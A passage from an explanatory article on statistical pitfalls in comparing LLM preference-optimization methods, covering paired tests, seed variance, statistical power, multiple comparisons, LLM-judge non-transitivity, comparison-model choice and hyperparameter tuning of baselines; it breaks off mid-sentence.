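These errors apply to the raw win rates. Gupta and colleagues base their main claim on the length-controlled win rates, for which the table gives no errors.

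### Comparing models on the same prompts

The calculation above treats the two samples as independent, but AlphaPO and SimPO responded to the same 805 prompts. Some prompts are hard for both models, perhaps because GPT-4 Turbo gave an especially good response to them. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and computing the standard error of the differences. The result depends on ρ, the correlation between the two models' scores:

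$$\mathrm{SE}(W_A-W_B)=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. The standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores. If this also holds for win rates, the standard error of AlphaPO's lead in the PairRM set-up falls from 2.03 to 1.43, and the lead is 2.8 standard errors instead of 2.0. With ArmoRM, the lead is only 0.7 standard errors instead of 0.5, and the correlation would have to be about 0.93 for it to be significant.

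Anyone with the per-prompt scores can calculate the correlation instead of guessing it. Gupta and colleagues plot how often AlphaPO beats the comparison model on prompts where SimPO doesn't, and vice versa, which is the kind of information a paired test uses.

Researchers can reduce the error further by sampling several responses per prompt and averaging the scores, which lowers the variation from sampling but not the variation between prompts. Wang found that sampling usually contributes more to the error of a paired difference than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

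Suppose AlphaPO's paired standard error of 1.43 combines a standard error of 1.28 from sampling responses with one of 0.64 from the choice of prompts. Averaging over five responses per prompt would lower the total to √(0.64² + 1.28²/5), or 0.86, but would require five times as many judge calls.

### Training the model again

Pairing and averaging compare two trained models more precisely, but a paper's claim is about two training methods. If method A's only run went well and method B's went badly, the resulting models really do differ, and any reasonable test would detect this with enough prompts. The difference could still vanish if the researchers trained both models again. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found that, on one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than expected by chance.

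Several 2026 papers measured how much scores vary between seeds. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained SimPO and their own method, GAPO, with three new seeds. GAPO gives less weight to preference pairs whose signal seems fragile. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested several methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after fixing a bug that had made different seeds produce identical runs. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared a DPO variant with standard DPO.

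| Source | Score | Seeds | Standard deviation between seeds, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cho and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 3 | SimPO 1.37, GAPO 0.72 |
| Li, 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K accuracy | 3 | IPO 0.22, DPO 0.61, KTO 1.77, SimPO 1.78 |
| Li, 3 billion parameters | GSM8K accuracy | 2 | DPO 2.01 |
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | Accuracy on its main benchmarks | 3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

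A standard deviation estimated from two or three runs is very uncertain, so the differences between methods here may not mean much. The AlpacaEval figures also include some noise from the responses and the judge, because each retrained model writes new responses. Still, the variation is sometimes as large as the standard errors that papers report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, found that the variance from training was roughly twice the sampling variance usually quoted.

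An overall average can also hide variation between runs. In *CaveBench* (2026), a physical-reasoning benchmark, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall but 57.0% and 55.0% on questions with four events. Two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35.0% and 41.5% on the four-event questions.

Suppose that retraining alone changes each method's score by a modest standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of AlphaPO's lead in the PairRM set-up then rises from 1.43 to 2.01. The lead, which looked secure after pairing, falls from 2.8 standard errors back to a borderline 2.0.

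Measuring this variation is better than assuming it. In Cho and colleagues' runs with three new seeds, GAPO led SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points, and the worst GAPO run beat the best SimPO run. A paired t-test on the three leads gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is decent evidence that GAPO's advantage in this set-up doesn't depend on a lucky run, though all the runs used the same 805 prompts. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also pairs by seed, computing DPO's gain over the SFT model separately for each of five seeds. The variation across seeds was much smaller than the gain itself.

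Retraining is affordable at this scale. Gupta and colleagues needed about 2.3 hours on eight GPUs to train a Mistral or Llama model. Training each of two methods five times would take about 184 GPU-hours, or about $550 at the $3 per GPU-hour that Li assumes, plus the cost of judging.

### How many prompts are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a test finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%.

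Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, calculated the power of comparisons on Arena-Hard v2.0. They used a sign test, which counts only the prompts on which two models get different verdicts against the comparison model. If one model is truly better on 55% of these decisive prompts and the other on 45%, the test needs 617 of them to reach 80% power:

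$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times 0.5+0.842\times\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.55-0.5}\right)^2\approx 617$$

Here 1.645 is the number of standard errors needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test, and 0.842 is the number of additional standard errors needed for 80% power. A two-sided test, which allows for either model being better, would need about 783.

Many prompts aren't decisive, because both models get the same verdict. Between 45% and 61% of prompts were decisive, depending on the comparison model, so the total needed rises to between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts. Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750. A test that also uses the strength of each preference needs about 930, which is still too many. Detecting a larger edge of 60% to 40% takes only 251 to 341 prompts.

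If 61% of prompts are decisive, meaning one model wins and the other loses, and those prompts split 55% to 45%, the models' win rates differ by 6.1 points. Many published leads are smaller than this.

A similar calculation gives the smallest lead that can be reliably detected with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. A two-sided test has 80% power when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Using the standard errors estimated for AlphaPO, that is 5.7 points without pairing and 4.0 points with it. Only one of AlphaPO's leads over SimPO, the 4.07 points in the PairRM set-up, reaches the 4.0-point threshold.

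Low power also makes the significant results misleading. If a method is truly 2 points better and the paired standard error is 1.43, a test would find a significant advantage only 29% of the time. When it did, the measured lead would be at least 2.8 points, because anything smaller isn't significant. If researchers published only the significant results, every published lead would be at least 40% larger than the true one.

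### Testing many methods

A table with several methods and benchmarks gives chance more opportunities to produce a winner. If two methods are equally good, a test at the 5% level wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. For 19 independent tests, the probability of at least one such false positive is

$$1-0.95^{19}\approx 0.62$$

In some of these cases the new method would look worse. The probability that at least one method looks significantly *better* is about 38%, which is still far more than 5%.

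The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 19 tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026, which keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. Li used this threshold to compare 19 variants with DPO. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO with a p-value of 0.013, which would be significant in a single test but isn't after the correction.

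The Bonferroni correction works even if the tests are related, but it can then be stricter than necessary. Comparisons in the same table usually share prompts and rival methods, so their errors tend to be correlated and 62% is an overestimate of the risk. Arawjo therefore advises against using Bonferroni by default and recommends corrections that account for that dependence.

A stricter threshold also lowers power. Li states that five seeds per method give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but this looks far too optimistic. The standard calculation gives about 20% even without a correction, and reaching 80% would take 26 seeds per method. ORPO's failure to pass the threshold is therefore weak evidence that it is no better than DPO.

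Gupta and colleagues, for example, compare AlphaPO with SimPO in four set-ups, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125. AlphaPO's lead with PairRM on Llama 3 has a p-value of 0.045 if the samples are treated as independent, which is above the threshold, but about 0.005 if their correlation is 0.5, which is below it. The problem is bigger in the main table of *SimPO*, which allows 160 comparisons between SimPO and the eight other methods. Few readers would correct for them all, but some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

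### Reporting the best run

Readers can correct for 19 tests only if they know there were 19. Researchers also try different settings, save several checkpoints during training, and sometimes retrain with another seed. If they report only the best score, it will on average be too high, because picking the highest score favors runs that got lucky.

The size of this effect depends on the number of runs and how much they vary. Suppose that all runs are equally good and their scores follow a normal distribution. The best score then exceeds the true average by the following amounts:

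| Number of runs | Standard deviation of 0.4 points | Standard deviation of 1.4 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, close to what Cho and colleagues found for SimPO, and each method reports its best run, a new method with 20 runs would beat an equally good one with 3 runs by about 1.4 points on average. The printed standard error would be the same as for a single run. The inflation from selecting the best run cancels out only if both methods get the same number of runs and their scores vary equally.

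The runs usually differ in their settings, so part of the best run's advantage is real. But researchers often choose the settings using the same benchmark on which they report the result. Gupta and colleagues say SimPO's final model was selected for its win rate on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2, and in their own detailed table they report "the best run" of each method.

Cho and colleagues checked such a score with new seeds. During development they used seed 42, which gave 35.70 for GAPO and 32.10 for SimPO. The main table has the same figures, rounded. The three new seeds averaged 34.51 and 31.44, so GAPO's lead fell from 3.60 to 3.07 points. GAPO's development score was higher than all three of its new ones. One would expect this if lucky results had influenced the researchers' choices, although a single development seed can't prove that they did.

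New seeds don't correct for settings that happen to suit the benchmark's particular prompts. For that, researchers need prompts that weren't used to choose the settings. They could choose the settings on half of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and report the score on the other half, but the standard error would then be about 40% larger. Choosing the settings on a separate set of prompts leaves all 805 for the final comparison.

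## The choice of comparison model

When a paper reports that SimPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2, the judge has compared each model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, not with the other model's. The researchers infer the order of the two methods from their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. More prompts and training seeds make those win rates more precise, but not the inference more reliable.

Researchers use one shared comparison model to save money. Comparing every pair among *M* models takes *M*(*M* − 1)/2 matches, where a match covers every prompt in the benchmark. Each set-up in *SimPO* has ten models, so comparing every pair on AlpacaEval would take 45 × 805 = 36,225 comparisons. Comparing each model only with the shared one takes ten matches, or 8,050 comparisons. Adding an eleventh model would then take one more match instead of ten.

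### When the order depends on the opponent

The inference assumes that preferences are transitive: if the judge prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on 60% of prompts. The ranking then depends entirely on the comparison model:

| Comparison model | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
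| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Every model comes first once. With A as the comparison model, C also ranks above B, although B beats C when they meet directly.

Changing the comparison model can change the ranking even without a cycle. If A beats B on 55% of prompts and C on 60%, while B beats C on 70%, then A is the best model in direct matches, but B ranks higher when C is the comparison model. This can't happen under the Bradley-Terry model, where a higher strength score means a higher win rate against every opponent, but real models don't have to fit that assumption.

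A judge's overall results can form a cycle even when its preferences on each prompt are consistent. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of coding, mathematics and poetry prompts, and the judge ranks the models A, B, C on coding; B, C, A on mathematics; and C, A, B on poetry. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts.

### Non-transitivity on AlpacaEval

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They took 20 models that appear on both the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena leaderboards, from Vicuna-13B to GPT-4o, and reused their saved responses to AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was the main judge, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as a weaker alternative. The judge compared each pair of responses twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four preferences.

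Their simpler measure is the share of prompts on which the verdicts for three models contradict each other. A preference between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie, so each of the three pairs has three possible outcomes, which makes 27 combinations. Of these, 14 don't fit any ranking of the three models. Only two of the 14 are full cycles, and the other 12 involve ties, for instance when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C.

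| Models compared | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4-0314 | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, contradictions were most common in the last row, where all three models are about equally strong. Removing the tie band eliminates most of these contradictions.

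A count treats slight and large contradictions alike, so Xu and colleagues also measured their size. They use the Bradley-Terry model to predict the preference for one pair from the observed preferences for the other two, then measure how far the prediction is from the observed preference. The same reasoning applies to models' overall win rates. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Opus, but it won 72%.

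The researchers then ranked the 20 models 20 times, with each model in turn as the comparison model. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every list. On average, two lists gave 61% of the models the same rank. Xu and colleagues conclude that rankings based on one comparison model are unreliable, but these figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. A model that moves one place counts the same as one that moves ten. Sampling error alone would also cause some swaps, since four of the 20 models have raw AlpacaEval win rates between 21.4% and 22.6%.

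Whole models formed a cycle only when the researchers kept a single randomly chosen verdict for each comparison instead of averaging four. In that one cycle, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

### Position bias as a cause

Xu and colleagues attribute the contradictions to two causes, position bias and shifts in the judge's own criteria. The evidence for position bias is much stronger. For the three closely matched models in the last row of the table, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on all three pairs stayed the same when the order of the responses changed on 217 of the 805 prompts. Only one of those prompts produced a contradiction, compared with 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues infer the second cause from contradictions that occur without position bias, but there was only one such contradiction for these three models.

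Showing each pair in both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44% compared with picking one order at random. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason before its verdict increased the number of prompts with stable verdicts from 217 to 301, but contradictions also rose, from 68 to 153. One likely reason is that written reasoning makes preferences nearly all-or-nothing, so verdicts that flip with the order become ties, and ties account for most contradictions.

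### Tournaments and their cost

Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament that compares every model with every other and fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the results. For larger leaderboards, they suggest Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM), which needs fewer comparisons. SWIM first compares a new model with a randomly chosen ranked model and gives the new model a provisional strength score. It then repeatedly matches the new model with whichever remaining model has the closest score, updating the scores after each match. The number of matches per new model grows only with the logarithm of the number of models already ranked.

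| Design | Matches to rank 20 models | Matches to add one more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One comparison model | 19 | 1 |
| SWIM | 65 | 5 |
| Round-robin | 190 | 20 |

The researchers tested the rankings against human votes on Chatbot Arena. They used Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With length control, tau was 0.821 for AlpacaEval and 0.863 for the round-robin. AlpacaEval put 17 of the 190 pairs in the wrong order, and the round-robin put 13. In tests without length control, SWIM did almost as well as the round-robin.

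Four pairs is a small gain for ten times as many matches, and some of it may come simply from having more verdicts. Adding length control to ordinary AlpacaEval scores corrected far more pairs, 18 in all, and raised tau from 0.632 to 0.821.

Other evidence suggests that contradictory verdicts do limited harm to rankings. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judge models compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. They found no full cycles. Nearly all the contradictions arose because two differences were each too small to call but added up to a visible one, which is reasonable behaviour for a judge. Gemma-3-4B's verdicts were contradictory on 27% of triplets of school texts, against about 11% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet the two models ranked the texts about equally well. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested a method that repairs rankings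 by removing contradictions between verdicts on text summaries. For three of four judges, the repaired ranking was no closer to human ratings than a ranking by simple win rate.

These results are less reassuring for papers on preference optimization, where a new method and its rivals usually start from the same SFT model and end up close together. Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs matter little because they barely affect a ranking, but their argument is about rankings of widely spaced items. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' agreement with Chatbot Arena fell sharply for close pairs. With GPT-4o as judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by 25 points when the comparison was limited to pairs within about 40 rating points of each other. A model with a 40-point lead is expected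 to win about 56% of comparisons.

### Strong and weak comparison models

Gao and colleagues also found that comparing each model with one shared comparison model can work nearly as well as comparing all pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo judged 18 models on Arena-Hard's prompts, comparing all pairs gave a Spearman rank correlation of 0.938 with Chatbot Arena, and comparing each model only with GPT-4-0314 gave 0.928. But for most of the strong judges, stronger comparison models produced worse rankings.

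Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied this choice on a larger scale. They collected 866,250 verdicts from five open-weight judges, covering every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. From these they worked out the ranking that each model would have produced as the sole comparison model, and compared each of these rankings with the ranking from all pairs and with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. The table gives some results for the judge DeepSeek-V3, along with the share of informative comparisons, which the formula below defines.

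| Comparison model | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Tau with human ranking | Informative comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

The strongest model, o3, was the worst comparison model by both measures and under all five judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that a poor choice lowers the correlation with the human ranking by 0.19, which is the gap between o3 and Gemma 3 27B, the model that came closest to the all-pairs ranking. The widest gap in their results is 0.257, between o3 and Qwen3 32B, which agreed best with the human ranking. About 79% of pairs are in the human order when Qwen3 32B is the comparison model, compared with about 66% for o3.

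Very strong and very weak comparison models are poor choices for ranking other models because their results hardly vary. If o3 beats both A and B on a prompt, the result is little evidence of which of the two is better. o3 beat all 21 other models on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts. A very weak model is also uninformative, because nearly every other model beats it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure this with what they call informativeness:

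$$I=\frac{1}{N\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a<b}\mathbb{1}\big[v_{i,a}\neq v_{i,b}\big]$$

*N* is the number of prompts and *M* the number of models. The verdict *v* for model *a* on prompt *i* runs from −2 for a clear loss against the comparison model to 2 for a clear win. The bracket is 1 if models *a* and *b* got different verdicts and 0 otherwise. *I* is therefore the share of decisive prompts, averaged over all pairs of models.

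If four models all clearly lose on a prompt, none of the six pairs of models differ. If two clearly win and two clearly lose, four of the six pairs differ. With only wins and losses, informativeness could never be much above one half. The five-level scale allows o3 Mini to reach 61%. On that scale, a slight loss also differs from a clear one, which explains how o3 can reach 45% while winning so often.

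Across the 22 comparison models, informativeness explained about 59% of the variation in agreement with the all-pairs ranking. It can't be the whole explanation, because o3's agreement with the human ranking stayed well below average even with all 750 prompts. If the only problem with o3 were that it made many prompts uninformative, adding more prompts would fix it. Perhaps the few prompts on which a model can beat o3 are unusual.

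The evidence against weak comparison models is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick did badly under most judges but was among the better choices under GPT-OSS 120B. A test of 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts gave a clearer result. Falcon 40B was the weakest comparison model, with a tau of 0.600 against the all-pairs ranking, followed by GPT-4 Turbo Preview, apparently AlpacaEval's own default, with 0.782. The best two, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, both reached 0.964.

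Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the comparison model matters about as much as the judge. The correlation between the all-pairs ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.333 to 0.514 depending on the judge. Comparing this range with the one across comparison models slightly favors their conclusion, because the best and worst of 22 comparison models will usually be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. But picking a reasonable comparison model takes little work, since ten randomly chosen prompts were enough to identify the least informative models.

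### Small models against GPT-4 Turbo

Papers on preference optimization often use a comparison model far stronger than the models being trained. In the Llama-3-Base set-up of Meng and colleagues, the raw win rates against GPT-4 Turbo are 4.6% for the SFT model, 15.5% for DPO and 20.3% for SimPO. If each verdict were a simple win or loss, DPO and SimPO could differ on at most 36% of the prompts, and only if they never both won on the same prompt. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, they would differ on about 15% of the prompts, or 120 of 805, and both would lose on about three quarters.

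AlpacaEval's graded preferences recover some information from the losses. The problem is also smaller in the Llama-3-Instruct setup, where raw win rates range from 25% to 40%.

The strength of the comparison model also affects how large a lead looks, even if preferences are perfectly transitive. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 15.5% and 20.3% imply the following results against other opponents:

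| Comparison model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.5% | 20.3% | 4.8 |
| A model halfway between DPO and SimPO | 45.9% | 54.1% | 8.2 |
| DPO itself | 50.0% | 58.1% | 8.1 |
| A model that DPO beats 95% of the time | 95.0% | 96.3% | 1.3 |

If one paper reports an 8-point lead over its comparison model and another reports a 5-point lead, readers can't tell which method produced the larger improvement without knowing how strong the comparison models were.

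### Direct and indirect comparison

When a new training method has an obvious rival, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend having the judge compare the two methods' responses directly, instead of comparing each with a third model's. For two or three models, they advise comparing all pairs, which takes no more comparisons than using an outside model. To rank four or more, they would keep a shared comparison model, choose one of medium strength, and report its informativeness.

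A direct match answers the paper's question, usually more precisely than an indirect one. If SimPO beats DPO on 58.1% of prompts, a match on 805 prompts would put it about 4.7 standard errors above an even split. The indirect lead of 4.8 points is only about 3.5 standard errors, assuming the same correlation of 0.5, and needs twice as many comparisons. Length control would also be more relevant in a direct match, because it would adjust for the difference in length between the two methods' responses.

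Direct comparison doesn't have to take many matches either. Testing SimPO against each of the other nine models in a set-up would take nine matches, one fewer than Meng and colleagues needed with GPT-4 Turbo as the comparison model. The nine results wouldn't establish with certainty how the rivals rank among themselves, but that ranking isn't necessary in a paper proposing SimPO.

There are good reasons to keep a shared comparison model as well:

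- Later researchers can add a method without collecting new verdicts on all the old ones, provided the judge is still available.
- A direct win doesn't show that either model is any good. SimPO could beat DPO on 58% of prompts even if both had become worse than the SFT model.
- A fixed comparison model leaves researchers less freedom. If they can choose whom to play, they can pick the rival that their method happens to beat.
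- Direct matches between similar models are hard to judge. Among the three closely matched models that Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-4 Turbo's preference changed sides with the order of the responses on about 40% of prompts for each pair. This would pull a true 58% towards 50% and use up some of the gain in precision.

Comparing two methods directly gives better evidence that one beats the other than comparing each with the same third model, but the shared comparison helps show how good both models are. Some papers report both. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which adds rating gaps to DPO's training data, reports each method's win rate against GPT-4 and the win rates between every pair of methods.

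## How well the rival methods are tuned

A direct match between a SimPO model and a DPO model shows which one the judge prefers. But each model's performance also depends on the settings its makers chose, such as beta and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. If the DPO settings are poor, SimPO can win without being the better method. Meng and colleagues themselves call tuning crucial for all the methods they tested, including DPO and SimPO.

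### How a rival ends up with poor settings

Rival methods often get less tuning because researchers know their own method best and have more reason to keep trying settings for it. A method with an extra setting also gets more runs, even if the researchers treat every setting alike. If they try every combination of four values per setting, DPO takes 16 runs to cover the learning rate and beta, while SimPO takes 64 because it also has gamma.

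Researchers can save training runs by copying a rival method's settings from another paper, but those settings may suit only that paper's model and data. Copying the rival's score is riskier, because the two methods may have learned from different preference pairs. In the AlphaPO results, using a stronger reward model to pick the training pairs raised SimPO's raw win rate on Llama-3-Instruct from 36.9% to 46.5%, a larger gain than most papers claim for a new loss.

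Tuning a method on the test benchmark inflates its score. If researchers search for good settings for their own method but copy the rival's settings, only their own method gets this advantage.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, avoided tuning on their test benchmark, AlpacaEval. Their DPO variant, cDPO, gradually shifts the emphasis during training from raising the probability of chosen responses to lowering that of rejected ones. They chose the settings and the checkpoint by win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. They then trained each method with three seeds and tested it on AlpacaEval against its own SFT model.

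Wang and colleagues' procedure doesn't guarantee that DPO was well tuned. They tuned when cDPO's shift begins and ends, but list only one DPO configuration per model, always with a beta of 0.1. On Llama-3-8B, standard DPO won 67.1% of comparisons, and alternative cDPO schedules won between 69.5% and 77.5%. The researchers point out that the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky schedule. But they compare every schedule with the same DPO result, so if DPO's settings were poor, all the schedules would look good.

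DPO was once the new method being compared with a poorly tuned rival. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023, they reported that it matched or beat PPO on summarization and dialogue. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues identified the details PPO depends on, including large batches, and found that a well-configured PPO beat DPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues also found PPO ahead, by a few points at most, and found that better preference data mattered more. As Li notes, both studies covered only two or three algorithms, so they couldn't settle the claims made for DPO's many variants.

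### What tuning is worth for DPO

Mahadik and colleagues measured how much DPO's settings matter by training Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with different learning rates and betas. They scored the models on four chat benchmarks and seven tests with fixed answers. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. That gap is larger than DPO's entire gain over the SFT model, which was 176 points.

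The worst settings left the model below its starting point. If the 176 points belong to the best setting, as seems likely, the worst is about 119 points below the SFT model and would win only a third of comparisons against it. The settings weren't extreme. The learning rate and beta each varied by a factor of eight, from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and from 0.01 to 0.08. A "new method" identical to DPO could easily beat it if its authors tuned the new method and left DPO at a bad setting.

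Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so luck must account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it. For sixteen equally good settings to spread over 295 points by chance, the standard deviation between seeds would have to be about 84 Elo points, enough to turn an even match into a 62% win rate.

### Why validation loss and copied settings fail

Researchers who want to keep the test benchmark out of their tuning could use validation loss, the DPO loss on preference pairs held back from training. It takes little compute and needs no judge, but it turned out to be a poor guide for tuning.

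Mahadik and colleagues score each choice of setting by its regret, which is 0 for the best available setting and 1 for the worst. Picking the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the fixed-answer tests and 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. A random pick would average about 0.5 if the scores were evenly spread. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest validation loss was the worst one for chat.

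Validation loss is an unreliable guide to overall performance, partly because beta is part of the loss, so losses at different betas aren't on the same scale. But comparing learning rates at a fixed beta didn't solve the problem. The rank correlation between validation loss and overall performance, counting a lower loss as better, still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size.

Settings also transferred badly between model sizes. On the chat benchmarks, the nine settings tested at every size ranked in a similar order for the 0.6B and 1.7B models (a correlation of 0.70), and also for the three models from 4B to 14B (correlations of 0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between a model in the smaller group and one in the larger group was negative. Researchers who tune on a small model to save money could therefore end up with some of the worst settings for a larger one.

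Changing the training data had a similar effect. Mahadik and colleagues first ran the nine settings on Dolci, then repeated them on UltraFeedback, an older preference dataset about a quarter the size. The table gives the best setting for each dataset, judged on all eleven benchmarks, and the regret from using Dolci's best setting on UltraFeedback.

| Model size | Best on Dolci (learning rate, beta) | Best on UltraFeedback (learning rate, beta) | Regret |
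| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings on one dataset was the worst on the other. The content of the data may not be the only cause, because training took 2,031 steps on Dolci and only about 469 on UltraFeedback, and a shorter run may need a higher learning rate. Many of the best settings also lie at the edge of the grid, so better ones may lie outside it. Whatever the reason, the settings fail when a researcher copies them from one dataset to the other.

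The best setting depends on the benchmark. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the chat benchmarks and ten times as high on the fixed-answer tests. A DPO recipe tuned for knowledge and reasoning tests may therefore do badly on AlpacaEval.

Short trial runs on the actual model and data worked better. After about 30% of training on Dolci, the ranking of the settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. For the 4B model, the setting that led at that point also finished first, while the setting copied from the 1.7B model finished last.

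### Eight losses after tuning

Mahadik and colleagues studied only DPO, so their results don't show whether its variants would still beat a well-tuned DPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tested this with eight losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026). For each model, they ran every method from the same SFT checkpoint on the same preference pairs, trying at least six values of beta and usually four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

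ASFT, which doesn't use a frozen reference model, originally had no beta parameter. Adding and tuning one raised its win rate on a summarization task by 43.4 points, to 87.2%. The other seven methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6% on the same task, so adding and tuning beta made far more difference to ASFT's score than the choice of loss made among those seven.

On chat, Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that most of the claimed advantages over DPO disappear after tuning. These are their Arena-Hard scores for Llama 3.1 8B, each with an error margin of about 1.5 to 2 points either way:

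| Pairwise losses | Score | Pointwise losses | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 21.5 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| DPO | 19.0 | ASFT | 13.5 |

SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison. It led by 7.5 in the Llama-3-Base set-up of Meng and colleagues, which used the same two datasets and a slightly older Llama. The way DPO was tuned may explain part of the difference. Meng and colleagues tried betas between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best values were below that range, at 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B.

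A lead of 2.5 points with these error margins is weak evidence that SimPO is better, but it doesn't show that the two are equal. On Mistral 7B, SimPO again had the highest Arena-Hard score, while IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. On mathematics with Qwen2.5 14B, DPO and ORPO practically tied for first, each averaging 32.8% over six tests, and SimPO scored 31.5%.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

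One difference did survive the tuning. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A pointwise loss pushes one score up and the other down separately. ORPO (without its fine-tuning term) and ASFT show the contrast most clearly, because they use the same score *r*:

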